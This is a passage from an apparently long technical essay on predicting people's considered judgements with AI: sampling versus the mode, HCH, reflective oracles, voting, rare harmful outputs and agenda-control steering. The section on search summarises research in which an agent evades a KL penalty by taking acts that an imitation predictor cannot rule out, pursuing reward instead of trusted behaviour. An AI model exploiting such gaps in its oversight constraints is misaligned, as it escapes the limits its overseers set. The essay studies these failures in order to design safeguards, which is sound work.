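Taylor gives a small example in her post on predicting HCH. A person would answer two questions with either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The AI can't predict which, so it gives each possible answer to each question a probability of 0.5. Both forecasts are reasonable, and the AI can also predict that the two answers will add up to 1. But if it samples each answer separately, they add up to 0 with probability 0.25 and to 2 with probability 0.25, so half of the time it returns a pair of answers that the person would never give.

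To avoid this, a predictor needs the *joint distribution*, which gives a probability to every combination of answers. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) illustrates the difference with two forecasters and a coin. The first thinks that each toss independently has a ⅔ probability of landing heads. The second thinks that the coin always lands the same way, with a ⅔ probability that it is always heads. They make the same forecast for any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

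Separate samples are like the first forecaster's tosses. They are correct if the spread in a person's answers comes from chance, but wrong if it comes from ignorance, because the same unknown fact then affects every run. So forecasting even two answers together requires knowing how much of the spread comes from ignorance.

Returning the mode for each question can also produce a contradiction. In the earlier trolley example, a person is drawn to three claims but cannot consistently hold all of them, and gives up whichever comes to mind last. If the six possible orders are weighted equally, the person keeps each claim in two thirds of the runs. The mode for each claim is therefore "accept", so a predictor that returns modes predicts that the person will accept all three, which happens in no run. A predictor that samples each answer separately predicts that the person will accept exactly two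 claims, as happens in every run, only 44% of the time.

Reporting a full distribution for each question separately is also not enough. In an example from *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), an object is white with probability 0.3 and spherical with probability 0.6. Infinitely many joint distributions fit these figures, and the probability of a white sphere could be anything from 0 to 0.3. Someone who gains 540 by correctly guessing "white sphere" and loses 50 by guessing it wrongly can expect anything between a loss of 50 and a gain of 127, so they cannot tell whether to make the guess.

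*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves more generally that predictions with the best possible logarithmic score on single answers can lead to decisions no better than random guesses. Training on the score for whole sets of answers avoids this. In experiments in *The Neural Testbed* (2021), methods that predicted single answers about equally well differed clearly in how well they predicted ten answers together.

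Joint prediction takes more computation, though. Twenty yes-or-no questions need only twenty probabilities if the predictor treats them separately, but their answers have about a million possible combinations. Researchers who forecast where pedestrians will walk also have to choose between separate and joint prediction. According to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), most early work predicted each person separately, and such predictions can combine into scenes that the joint distribution rules out.

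### A team of clones

Taylor gave up on predicting these correlations from the advice of untrusted experts. Her learning guarantee applies to single answers. Asking the person only one question cannot distinguish an expert that predicts the two answers will add up to 1 from an expert that predicts two independent coin tosses, since both forecast ½ for either question. Asking both questions would help, but each test would then require more answers from the person, and large computations depend on correlations among many answers.

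A correlation among many answers can be impossible to detect from only some of them. Suppose a person is equally likely to say yes or no to each of ten questions, but always says yes to an even number of them. Any nine of the answers look like nine tosses of a fair coin, so only someone who asks all ten questions can discover the pattern. Taylor concluded that an expert has too much freedom to change the correlations in ways that short experiments would hardly detect.

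Taylor suggested another way to think about separate samples, as the work of a team of clones. Each time the AI predicts an answer, it guesses anew whatever it doesn't know about the person, so one clone of Bob may prefer blue and the next green. The team's result could be useful even though it doesn't predict what Bob would achieve with exact copies of himself, and the clones become more alike as the AI learns more about Bob. Taylor thought that people could probably work with slightly different versions of themselves. She reports that Christiano shared her optimism about the clones and her pessimism about predicting the real collection of copies.

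Her optimism seems justified for questions such as who wins from a chess position, where it hardly matters which clone answers. Her optimism is harder to share when the answers have to serve a common purpose. Suppose that ten decisions about the bequest, such as whom to hire and how much to keep in cash, each depend on whether the money goes to plan A, B or C. If each call chooses the plan independently, with probabilities 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, all ten decisions will serve the same plan about once in 4,300 attempts.

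That failure comes from dividing one plan among runs that have no access to one another's conclusions, not from the predictor. The running example involves no ignorance on the predictor's part, so ten separate runs of the real person would disagree just as often.

### Keeping one person for every question

An alternative is to sample once and keep the result. In Taylor's example, the predictor draws one of the two possible people, then uses that person for both questions, and the answers always add up to 1. A predictor can do this without listing all the combinations in advance, because

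P(a, b) = P(a) · P(b | a).

The predictor samples an answer a to one question, adds it to a temporary log, and then samples an answer b to another question using the updated log. Christiano's J instead starts every call from the same log L. The predictor should not add its own answers to the permanent log, because it would then treat a guess about Bob's favourite colour as evidence about Bob.

Keeping the person fixed removes contradictions that come from ignorance, but chance can still cause others, because the same person may settle on plan A in one run and plan B in the next. To prevent these contradictions, the later question has to include the earlier conclusion, as in "Given that the money will go into an endowment, whom should we hire?" Alternatively, a single long run could deal with all the questions, but it would take more time and its transcript would be harder to predict.

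Relying on one draw is also riskier. Suppose the AI is 60% sure that Bob is cautious with money, and a hundred answers depend on it. With separate draws, about 60 answers suit Bob if he is cautious, and about 40 if he is not. With one shared draw, there is a 52% chance that all hundred suit him and a 48% chance that none do. The average is 52 either way. Separate draws are safer for a hundred small, unrelated purchases, but when the answers are parts of one plan, getting about half of them right may be worth no more than getting none right.

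Current language models may make simulated people too coherent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a finding by Shi and Haupt that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions are too strongly correlated. It also cites work in which neither describing a person to the model nor training it on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. A predictor that uses the same simulated person for every question may therefore avoid contradictions by making that person's opinions more consistent than any real person's.

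### Humans consulting HCH

Taylor wanted to predict HCH, in which a single question can lead to a very large number of linked questions. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, Christiano imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, but said it had plenty of problems.

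It is essentially his earlier condition J = R[J] in a new form. To prove a theorem, for example, Hugh might identify three smaller results that would let him prove it, and ask the machine about each. Each copy either proves its result or divides it further. A reader, cousin_it, asked what ten levels of copies could achieve if each copy had one day to think and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was in the right range to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

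When every question leads only to simpler ones, randomness passes up the tree. The lowest copies answer unaided. A copy on the next level receives random answers to its sub-questions and adds some randomness of its own when it combines them. Suppose a copy recommends a plan only if the answers to three sub-questions are all yes, and each is independently yes with probability 0.9. It then recommends the plan with probability 0.73. If the level above needs three such recommendations, its probability of yes is 0.39, and one level higher it is 0.06. If one yes out of three were enough, the probability would instead rise from 0.9 to 0.999 in one level. So a small uncertainty at the bottom can change the final answer or have almost no effect on it, depending on how Hugh combines the answers he receives.

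Christiano also defines a version that somebody could build, HCHᴾ, which is an algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. P replaces Hugh at every point in the tree. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to be less accurate than P's prediction of HCH but easier to implement. If P's model of Hugh is imperfect and P samples each answer separately, HCHᴾ is Taylor's team of clones.

### Why a random solution always exists

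Questions do not always lead to simpler ones. The answer to one may depend on a second, which depends on a third, which depends on the first. All three answers then have to be consistent with one another. The case of the contrary person, who forces J to return yes half of the time, is the smallest example of such a loop.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, study such loops among computer programs. Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. Their version of the contrary person is a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle is consistent if it gives each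 answer half of the time.

Only a tie is consistent here, so a machine that must name one answer as the mode cannot be consistent. A consistent machine must choose at random between the tied answers, as the reflective oracle does.

A graph shows why a random solution exists for every yes-or-no question. Let p be the probability that J returns yes, and F(p) the probability that a person with access to this J ends up writing yes. When F(p) is plotted against p, the curve starts on or above the diagonal F(p) = p at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and J is consistent wherever it does.

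The curve has no jumps because J samples its answers. A tiny change in p makes each answer from J only slightly more or less frequent, so it can change the person's probabilities only slightly. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if a program consults the oracle a limited number of times, its probability of outputting 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities. If J instead always gave the more likely answer, it would switch from always no to always yes as p passed ½, and the contrary person's curve would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal.

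For many questions at once, Christiano relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If somebody crumples a map of a city and drops it on the ground in that city, some point on the map must lie directly above the place it represents. In the same way, some set of probabilities for all of J's answers must reproduce itself when the person reflects with J. The theorem doesn't show how to find that set, or whether its answers are good. For reflective oracles, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that an algorithm can get as close as one likes to a solution, but nobody knows at a given moment how close it is.

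### The same person, two opposite conclusions

There may also be too many solutions. Suppose that a person facing a yes-or-no question asks J the same question three times and adopts the majority answer. They write yes if two or three of the answers are yes, so

F(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This equals p when p is 0, ½ or 1, so J could be consistent by always returning no, by tossing a fair coin or by always returning yes.

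The outcome then depends on where the process starts. Suppose that developers train J in rounds, each time to match a person who has just used the previous version. If J starts with a 0.55 probability of answering yes, successive rounds raise it to 0.575, 0.611, 0.664, 0.737, 0.829, 0.923, 0.983 and 0.999. If it starts at 0.45, the probability falls symmetrically to 0.001. The person, the question and the arguments are the same in both cases, but the two versions of J end up giving opposite answers almost every time. Answering yes with probability ½ is also consistent, but training would hardly ever stay there, because each round multiplies a small distance from ½ by about 1.5.

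Here the recursion itself creates the path dependence, and the mathematics does not determine which solution to choose. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who use a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, if driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, each has a corresponding oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting one solution that all the players know, so the oracle already includes the choice of solution.

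The reader cousin_it asked whether HCH might have strange solutions and whether an approximation would lead to the right one. Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions, even for a given human, unless the queries are "well-founded", meaning that every chain of sub-questions ends. He wrote that somebody has to do the work of ruling out any bad solution, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

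One way to force every chain to end is to give each question a number and each of its sub-questions a number one lower. A copy that receives a zero must answer alone. Every probability then has a definite value, but that value may depend on the starting number chosen. If the person would say yes unaided with probability 0.55 and otherwise follows the majority of three answers, the probability of yes is 0.575 with one level and 0.999 with eight. For the contrary person, the probability alternates between 0.55 and 0.45 with each added level. The number of levels is therefore part of the setup, along with the wording and the order of arguments.

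Another remedy is for people to rely less on J. Suppose that the person follows J's majority in half of the runs and works the question out alone in the other half, concluding yes in 55% of those. The only consistent probability is then about 0.60, and training reaches it from any starting point. In this example, the same holds for anyone who relies on J in fewer than two thirds of the runs, because a change in J then always produces a smaller change in what they write. This suggests that the developers should ask people to form their own opinion before looking anything up, at least on questions that could lead back to themselves.

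### Errors over a hundred steps

Following a majority is dangerous in a loop, but it is also the standard cure for a different problem. A long computation contains many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the result. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, all of 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the system instead takes three samples at each step and follows the majority, a step fails only when at least two samples are wrong. Its error rate is

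3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³ = 0.000298,

and all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time. Taylor mentions voting of this kind as a way to stop local errors from spreading through a large team of clones.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting on a much longer chain. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system sampled answers from a small language model until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the right one wins with probability

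1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, while a lead of four would give 99%. The model's actual error rate was lower, and a lead of three was enough to complete every move correctly. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so under these conditions a surprisingly small lead can make a long computation reliable.

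Those conditions are hard to meet. The prompt contained the strategy for the puzzle, so each step had one correct move, and no wrong move was more probable than the right one. If the right answer has a probability below one half and competes with a single wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of choosing the right one, for the same reason that 0.45 drifts to zero. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports such a case on AIME-2025, a set of difficult math competition problems, where a majority vote over samples scored 56.7% while a single response scored 70.0%. Voting also helped little in programming, where correct answers can differ in wording and so split the vote.

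Voting also needs the errors to be independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that mistakes tended to cluster on particular steps, and they reduced this by discarding responses that were unusually long or in the wrong format. *Odds Law* gives a formula for what correlation costs. If any two votes have a correlation of γ, then n votes are worth about as much, in how sharply the vote share concentrates, as

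n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) derives. With γ at 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten. If a shared cause makes most voters wrong, adding more of them only makes the wrong result more certain.

Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between models from different families. Given those correlations, it estimates that if each agent is right 80% of the time, between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error would remain even with infinitely many votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong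 answer 87% of the time on average.

A predictor's ignorance about a person is a shared cause of this kind. If the AI gives blue a probability of 0.6 as Bob's favourite colour and Bob prefers green, a vote over 101 samples will almost certainly return blue. The clones will agree with one another, which removes many contradictions, but they will be wrong about Bob. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that in 43% of the cases where the majority of 16 responses was wrong, the vote had discarded a correct answer.

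### What voting does to a real division

Voting treats the less common answer as an error. On a contested question, that answer may be a conclusion that the person would reach in a large share of careful runs. Suppose that 60% of a person's runs end in yes and 40% in no. The same procedure that makes a chain of 100 steps reliable then changes this split:

| Samples per step | All 100 steps right, at 1% error each | A 60/40 split becomes |
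|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 60/40 |
| 3 | 97% | 65/35 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 68/32 |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 98/2 |

Taking the majority of three or five samples removes most of the errors and distorts the split only a little, but the distortion builds up if the system votes again at every level of a recursion. With votes of three, a 60% probability of yes becomes 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% over five levels. Voting also causes problems in loops with people who would otherwise be harmless. For the obedient person, who copies whatever J returns, any probability is consistent as long as J returns single samples. If J returns the majority of three samples, the probability drifts to 0 or 1, just as it does for the person who takes the vote themselves.

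Voting over samples lowers the probability of the least likely conclusions most. In the running example, where A, B and C have probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, a vote over three samples, with ties broken at random, would return them with probabilities of 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. With 101 samples, A would win about two thirds of the time and B about one third, while C, which the person reaches in one run out of five, would win less than 1% of the time. As the number of samples increases, the system therefore moves from returning a single sample towards always returning the mode.

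The system can keep more information by passing on vote counts. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers who report to three leads. If each worker is wrong 10% of the time and each lead passes on only the winner of three votes, the final majority is wrong in 0.23% of cases. If the leads pass on the vote counts, the final count covers all nine votes and is wrong in 0.09% of cases. For a contested question, the counts also show the person at the top that the copies below disagreed.

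Christiano recognised that deliberation is harder to protect from errors than ordinary computation, because several answers may be acceptable. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely, and the copies that favour good answers cannot agree on one, no vote can bring the risk of the bad answer below 1%. He suggested that three copies talk, each propose an action, and then vote for every proposal they approve of, which could prevent good answers from splitting the vote. But when the copies disagree for good reasons, the discussion becomes another part of the setup, and an early remark may determine what they agree on.

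It would be better to vote only on questions where the less common answer is a mistake by the person's own standards. One could check this by showing the person both answers in further runs, with the reasoning behind each and in varying order. If they nearly always recognise the same answer as a mistake, a vote removes errors. If they remain about as divided across runs as before, a vote would only hide the division, so the copies further up the tree should receive either a single sample or the probabilities.

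## Robustness to prediction errors and to steering

A predictor of considered judgements will get some probabilities wrong, and some of its users will want a particular answer. How much these errors or users can change the machine's behaviour depends on whether the predictor returns a sample, the mode or the full distribution.

### How far an honest error can spread

Let P be the person's true answer distribution, Q the predictor's forecast, and d the total variation distance between them, the measure behind SimBench's score. Here d is the total probability that Q moves from some answers to others, so no answer or group of answers can gain or lose more than d. If d is 0.02 and the machine acts on one sample from Q, the probability that it spends at least half of the bequest is within two percentage points of what it would be if the person had reflected.

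This guarantee weakens when a computation uses many samples. We can think of each sample as the person's real answer, replaced by something else with probability d. If d is 0.02 for each of 100 samples, the chance that all 100 answers are real is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

The mode is guaranteed to stay the same only if its lead exceeds 2d, because an error can move probability d from the leading answer to the runner-up. In the running example, A leads B by 0.42 to 0.38, so moving just over 0.02 from A to B makes B the mode. A machine that acts on samples would then behave differently in about 2% of cases, while a machine that acts on the mode would switch from A to B every time.

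Errors of that size are likely. If a model forecast one person's runs only as well as the best model forecasts groups on SimBench, d would be about 0.08 in the running example, and the mode would need a lead of 0.16 to be safe.

A flipped mode does little harm if the aim is only to match the person's answer. The true probability of the forecast's leading answer is at most 2d below that of the true leader. A machine that wrongly acts on B would match the person in 38% of runs instead of 42%. The practical problem is that two excellent predictors could always give opposite advice on the same bequest.

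When a person's reflection would almost always end in the same conclusion, outputting the most probable conclusion (the mode) is more robust to prediction errors than sampling one. If the true probabilities of conclusions A, B and C were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, A would remain the mode as long as each predicted probability was off by less than 0.41. With sampling, any error in a conclusion's predicted probability would change its chance of being output by the same amount.

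The full distribution also keeps the prediction error without magnifying it, and a reader who sees 0.399 for A and 0.401 for B can recognise that they are practically tied. If the best and worst outcomes of an action differ in value by V, an error of d changes the action's expected value by at most dV. If V is £10,000 and d is 0.02, the change is at most £200. But if one of the outcomes is a catastrophe, V is so large that even a small error can change the expected value greatly.

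### Rare bad answers

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.001 to a disastrous answer, D, on each call. A machine that draws 1,000 independent samples will receive D at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The 0.001 figure may even be accurate, since people occasionally write terrible things and a faithful sampler reproduces them at the same rate. A person who spends three days on each question would write one terrible answer in about eight years, and a friend might well catch it. A machine that calls the sampler 1,000 times an hour would receive one every hour on average.

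The risk over a million calls stays below 1% only if D's probability per call is below about one in 100 million. After n samples without D, we can be 95% confident only that its probability is below about 3/n, so establishing a probability this low by inspection would take about 300 million samples without D.

A rare answer can become common when people use each other's answers. Christiano considered the possibility of a "virus", an answer that leads whoever reads it to give the same answer to their own question. Suppose that each copy in a tree asks 50 sub-questions and that one infected reply is enough to infect it. If each copy at the bottom has a 0.001 probability of writing the virus, the probability that a copy writes it is 0.049 one level up, 0.92 at the next level and almost 1 above that. Christiano thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, and hoped that people could scrutinise their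 own reasoning closely enough to detect the virus.

An exact mode avoids both problems. It returns D only if D is more probable than every other answer, and even if an error of 0.02 went entirely to D, D would still be far less probable than A. In the tree, if every copy returned its most probable answer, the virus would never leave the bottom level.

When there are only a few possible conclusions, the predictor can find the mode by counting samples, and the mode would almost never be D. But this works only if someone recognises D as a separate conclusion. If the answer is a thousand-line program with one dangerous line, a count of programs that "do A" will include it. The machine also needs a particular program to run, and choosing the most probable one creates a different risk.

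### Why search favours overestimated answers

Nobody can list all the files a person might write, so finding the most probable one requires a search. The search can compare only the probabilities the predictor assigns, so it favours files whose probability the predictor overestimates.

In an invented example, a person would write one of 1,000 good answers, all equally likely. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.002 to one bad answer that the person would never write, and just under 0.001 to each good answer. The total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is only 0.002. A machine that samples from the predictor would get the bad answer once in 500 calls on average, but a machine that searches for the most probable answer would get it every time.

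A more thorough search makes this worse. If the predictor badly overestimates one answer in a million, a search through 1,000 candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search through a million has a 63% chance. The machine translation researchers saw the same pattern when exact search produced worse translations than the less thorough beam search.

The logarithmic score does little to prevent these overestimates. The penalty is infinite if a predictor gives zero probability to an answer that the person does write, but giving 0.001 to an answer that the person never writes, and scaling the other probabilities down to make room, lowers its average score by only 0.001. Training therefore pushes a predictor to leave some probability on every answer it cannot rule out.

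In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) analyse how an optimiser can exploit this leftover probability. Their agent maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from a predictor that imitates trusted humans. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which developers also use when they tune language models. In an unfamiliar situation, a predictor that allows for many hypotheses about the humans has to give some probability to acts they would never take, because it has too little evidence to exclude them. The agent can then choose those acts and incur only a small penalty.

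The proof pairs every model of the humans with a second model that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, and from then on pursues the reward. The second model is a slightly longer computer program, so the predictor gives it less weight. But if it is 20 bits longer, it still has at least 2⁻²⁰ times the weight of the first, or about a millionth. More training data from before the event does not help, because the two models predict it equally well.

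A machine that sampled from this predictor would pursue the reward about once in a million such events. An agent that pursued it every time would diverge from the predictor by only about 20 bits, so any penalty that allows 20 bits of divergence over the agent's lifetime would allow this behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also trained an agent against Mixtral, an old open language model, and found that the agent exploited the fact that Mixtral rarely rules out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure.

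A limit on total variation distance would be a worse safeguard even with a perfect predictor, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out. With a limit of 0.02, the agent could take any act with probability 0.02, including one the humans would never consider.

### Bounding errors on one side

What one wants for rare disasters is a guarantee that the predictor does not greatly overestimate anything. Taylor credits Christiano with the suggestion that, for every answer y, the forecast should satisfy

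Q(y) ≤ (1 + ε) P(y),

where P is the forecast of whichever expert is right about the person. Suppose that P(D) is one in a billion. A total variation distance of 0.02 would allow the predictor to give D a probability of 0.02, which is 20 million times too high. With ε at 0.05, the most it could give is 1.05 in a billion.

Christiano's rescaled minimum achieves this as long as the credible experts mostly agree. Let m(y) be the lowest probability that any of them gives to y, and let Z be the sum of these minimums over all y. If the correct expert is among them, m(y) is at most P(y), so Q(y) = m(y)/Z is at most P(y)/Z.

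The bound also limits the total variation distance from P to at most ε/(1 + ε), but it lets the predictor leave out good answers. With ε at 0.25, the probability of conclusion C in the running example could fall to zero, while those of A and B rose to 0.525 and 0.475. The bound does little to preserve the mode either. If the predictor overestimates both B and C by slightly more than 4%, A's probability falls below B's.

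The method also works badly when the experts disagree. If one gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, and the other gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, Z is only 0.2. Dividing by Z could make an answer five times as probable as it should be.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, take the same minimum but leave out the division. Their system imitates a human "demonstrator" in three steps:

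1. It ranks its models of the human by how well they have predicted so far, and keeps those with at least a share α of the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to choose.

When the two experts disagree about A and B, the system would act by itself in 20% of cases and ask the human in the other 80%. If the correct model is among those the system keeps, the total probability of an action y, including the times when the human chooses it, is at most P(y) plus the probability of asking times P(y). This bound has the same form as Christiano's, with the probability of asking as ε.

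The system queries the human less often as its models' predictions converge. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested it on an invented travel agency whose employee recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants variety in fixed proportions and leaves if the recommendations clearly do not follow them. The system started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 trials, it queried her an average of about 487 times for roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client left. A system that always gave the employee's most likely recommendation would have done worse, because a client who wants a Michelin star two nights out of three would leave after at most twelve starred restaurants in a row.

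Their main theorem shows that an event that would be very unlikely with the human in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. They argue that this matters because going from one in a billion to 1% is much more alarming than going from 1% to 2%, although both are increases of about one percentage point. People often have good reasons for keeping an event extremely rare.

The theorem's bound is too weak to use directly. With three possible actions, a starting weight of 0.1 on the correct model and α at 0.001, the bound on the risk of even a single step falls below 1 only if the human's own probability of the event has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. The theorem also requires the correct model to be among the candidates, and α to be well below that model's starting weight, which nobody knows. For slow judgements, every request also takes several days of someone's time.

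A more recent method can be used when some models are dishonest, even if we don't know which ones. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s of k models are safe. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects the answer, it tries again, and it abstains after R rejections.

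Suppose that one honest predictor gives A, B and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.399 and 0.001, a second honest predictor gives them 0.55, 0.449 and 0.001, and a malicious third gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Sampling from a predictor chosen at random would produce D in 10% of calls. With s = 2, the algorithm accepts D about 1% of the times it is drawn. With three attempts, it returns D in about 0.12% of calls and abstains in about 0.5%.

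In general, the risk of a bad answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that this bound applies to one question at a time, so the risk still builds up over many calls. The bound also doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models share. A more immediate difficulty for considered judgements is that even harmless language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, and the algorithm will then mostly abstain. Applying it to sorted conclusions would increase the overlap between the models' probabilities, but would again miss the dangerous line in the program.

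### Steering the answer

Someone who wants a particular conclusion can look for the input that produces it. Suppose an adviser wants B. With equal weights on the two orders of argument, B has a probability of 0.38. If the adviser makes sure the person meets the arguments in order 2, that probability rises to 0.46. A machine that samples would then choose B eight percentage points more often, while one that uses the mode would go from never choosing B to always choosing it.

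An adviser who mainly wants to prevent A gains more from the same move, because the probability of A falls by 0.18, from 0.42 to 0.24. This drop equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, so under sampling the move can't raise the probability of any conclusion or group of conclusions by more than 0.18.

With more setups to choose from, the adviser could raise B's probability further. If that probability averages 0.38 across 100 setups, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the setup most favourable to B would typically give it about 0.50. Nobody could try 100 setups on a real person, but the adviser could easily query a predictor about each one and submit only the one that works best.

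Redrawing is a problem only for samples. Someone who wants C and may draw up to ten times will get it with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A few thousand draws would probably produce even the disastrous answer, which has a probability of 0.001. Redrawing can also skew the result without bad faith. A manager who finds C strange and redraws once whenever it comes up reduces its probability from 0.20 to 0.04, and may believe they were only being careful.

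Redrawing can't change the mode, but whoever sorts the answers can change it by splitting them differently. If somebody divides A into three equally probable answers according to the reasons given, and B into two, each part of A has a probability of 0.14 and each part of B has 0.19. C then becomes the mode with 0.20, although it was the least probable of the three conclusions.

| Action | Conclusion wanted | Effect on a sample | Effect on the mode |
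|---|---|---|---|
| Choose order 2 | B | 38% to 46% | Never to always |
| Draw up to ten times | C | 20% to 89% | None |
| Split A into three and B into two | C | None | Never to always |

With the full distribution, redrawing and splitting gain nothing directly, but the choice of order still changes the numbers.

### Agenda control in committees

Political scientists have studied a closely related problem for decades. When a committee votes on options two at a time, whoever sets the agenda decides the order of the votes. Suppose that, from best to worst, the first of three members ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Then a majority prefers A to B, a different majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If the committee first votes between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A,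 and if it starts with C and A, the final winner is B. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore obtain any result by keeping the desired option until last.

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows how general this is. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) explains the result for options that differ in at least two respects, such as how much to spend and how soon. Unless some option can beat or tie every other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can use such a chain to reach any outcome, as long as the members vote sincerely. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends this to a much wider range of preferences and notes that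 the outcome can be one that every member likes less than some other available option.

A person with consistent preferences would choose the same option whatever the agenda. But a person can resemble a committee if they compare plans two at a time and prefer whichever does better on two of three criteria. If the criteria rank the plans as the three members do, the last plan to enter the comparison always wins. Sampling then gives no protection, because each order leads to a single conclusion with probability 1. In the running example, the order only shifts the probabilities.

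The best-known experiments on agendas grew out of a large flying club's choice of a fleet of aircraft, which Plott and Levine describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier meetings had narrowed the possibilities to a few hundred, members had strong and conflicting opinions about them, and the club was to decide by majority vote in a single meeting. Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone. In an earlier version, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), they reported several series of laboratory experiments as well as the real case, and claimed that the influence was systematic enough to model mathematically.

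A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), says that the experiments leave little doubt about the agenda's effect when members can hardly talk to one another, but that nobody had yet established where else it holds. The parallel with predicted reflection is therefore closer when a person meets the arguments alone, in an order someone else has chosen, than when they can discuss the order with a friend.

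Feld and colleagues list several limits on the chair's power:

- The chair has to know the members' preferences.
- If the chair announces the whole agenda in advance, members who know one another's preferences can vote strategically. The chair then cannot obtain an option that loses to the status quo and beats nothing that the status quo would not also beat.
- If the status quo enters the final vote, as parliamentary procedure often requires, only an option that a majority prefers to it can win.
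- Moving away from the centre of opinion usually takes an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly from one side to the other.

A predictor removes the first limit, because the adviser can use it to learn in advance how the person will respond to each order. The fourth limit is weaker in a long reflection, which leaves room for many steps. The second and third suggest improvements to the setup. The person could see a list of all the arguments before considering any of them, and could compare their final conclusion directly with their initial opinion. These measures would help only if the person used them to notice and correct for the effect of the order, and the experiments on philosophers give some reason to doubt that this would happen.

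Political scientists also disagree about how far strategic voting restrains a chair. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that the results showing more restraint assume one special type of agenda. If the chair can use any type that common parliamentary practice allows, the agenda has more influence, even when members vote strategically. By analogy, a rule that fixes the order of the arguments might do little if the adviser can still decide how to divide the question into parts.

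### Defences against steering

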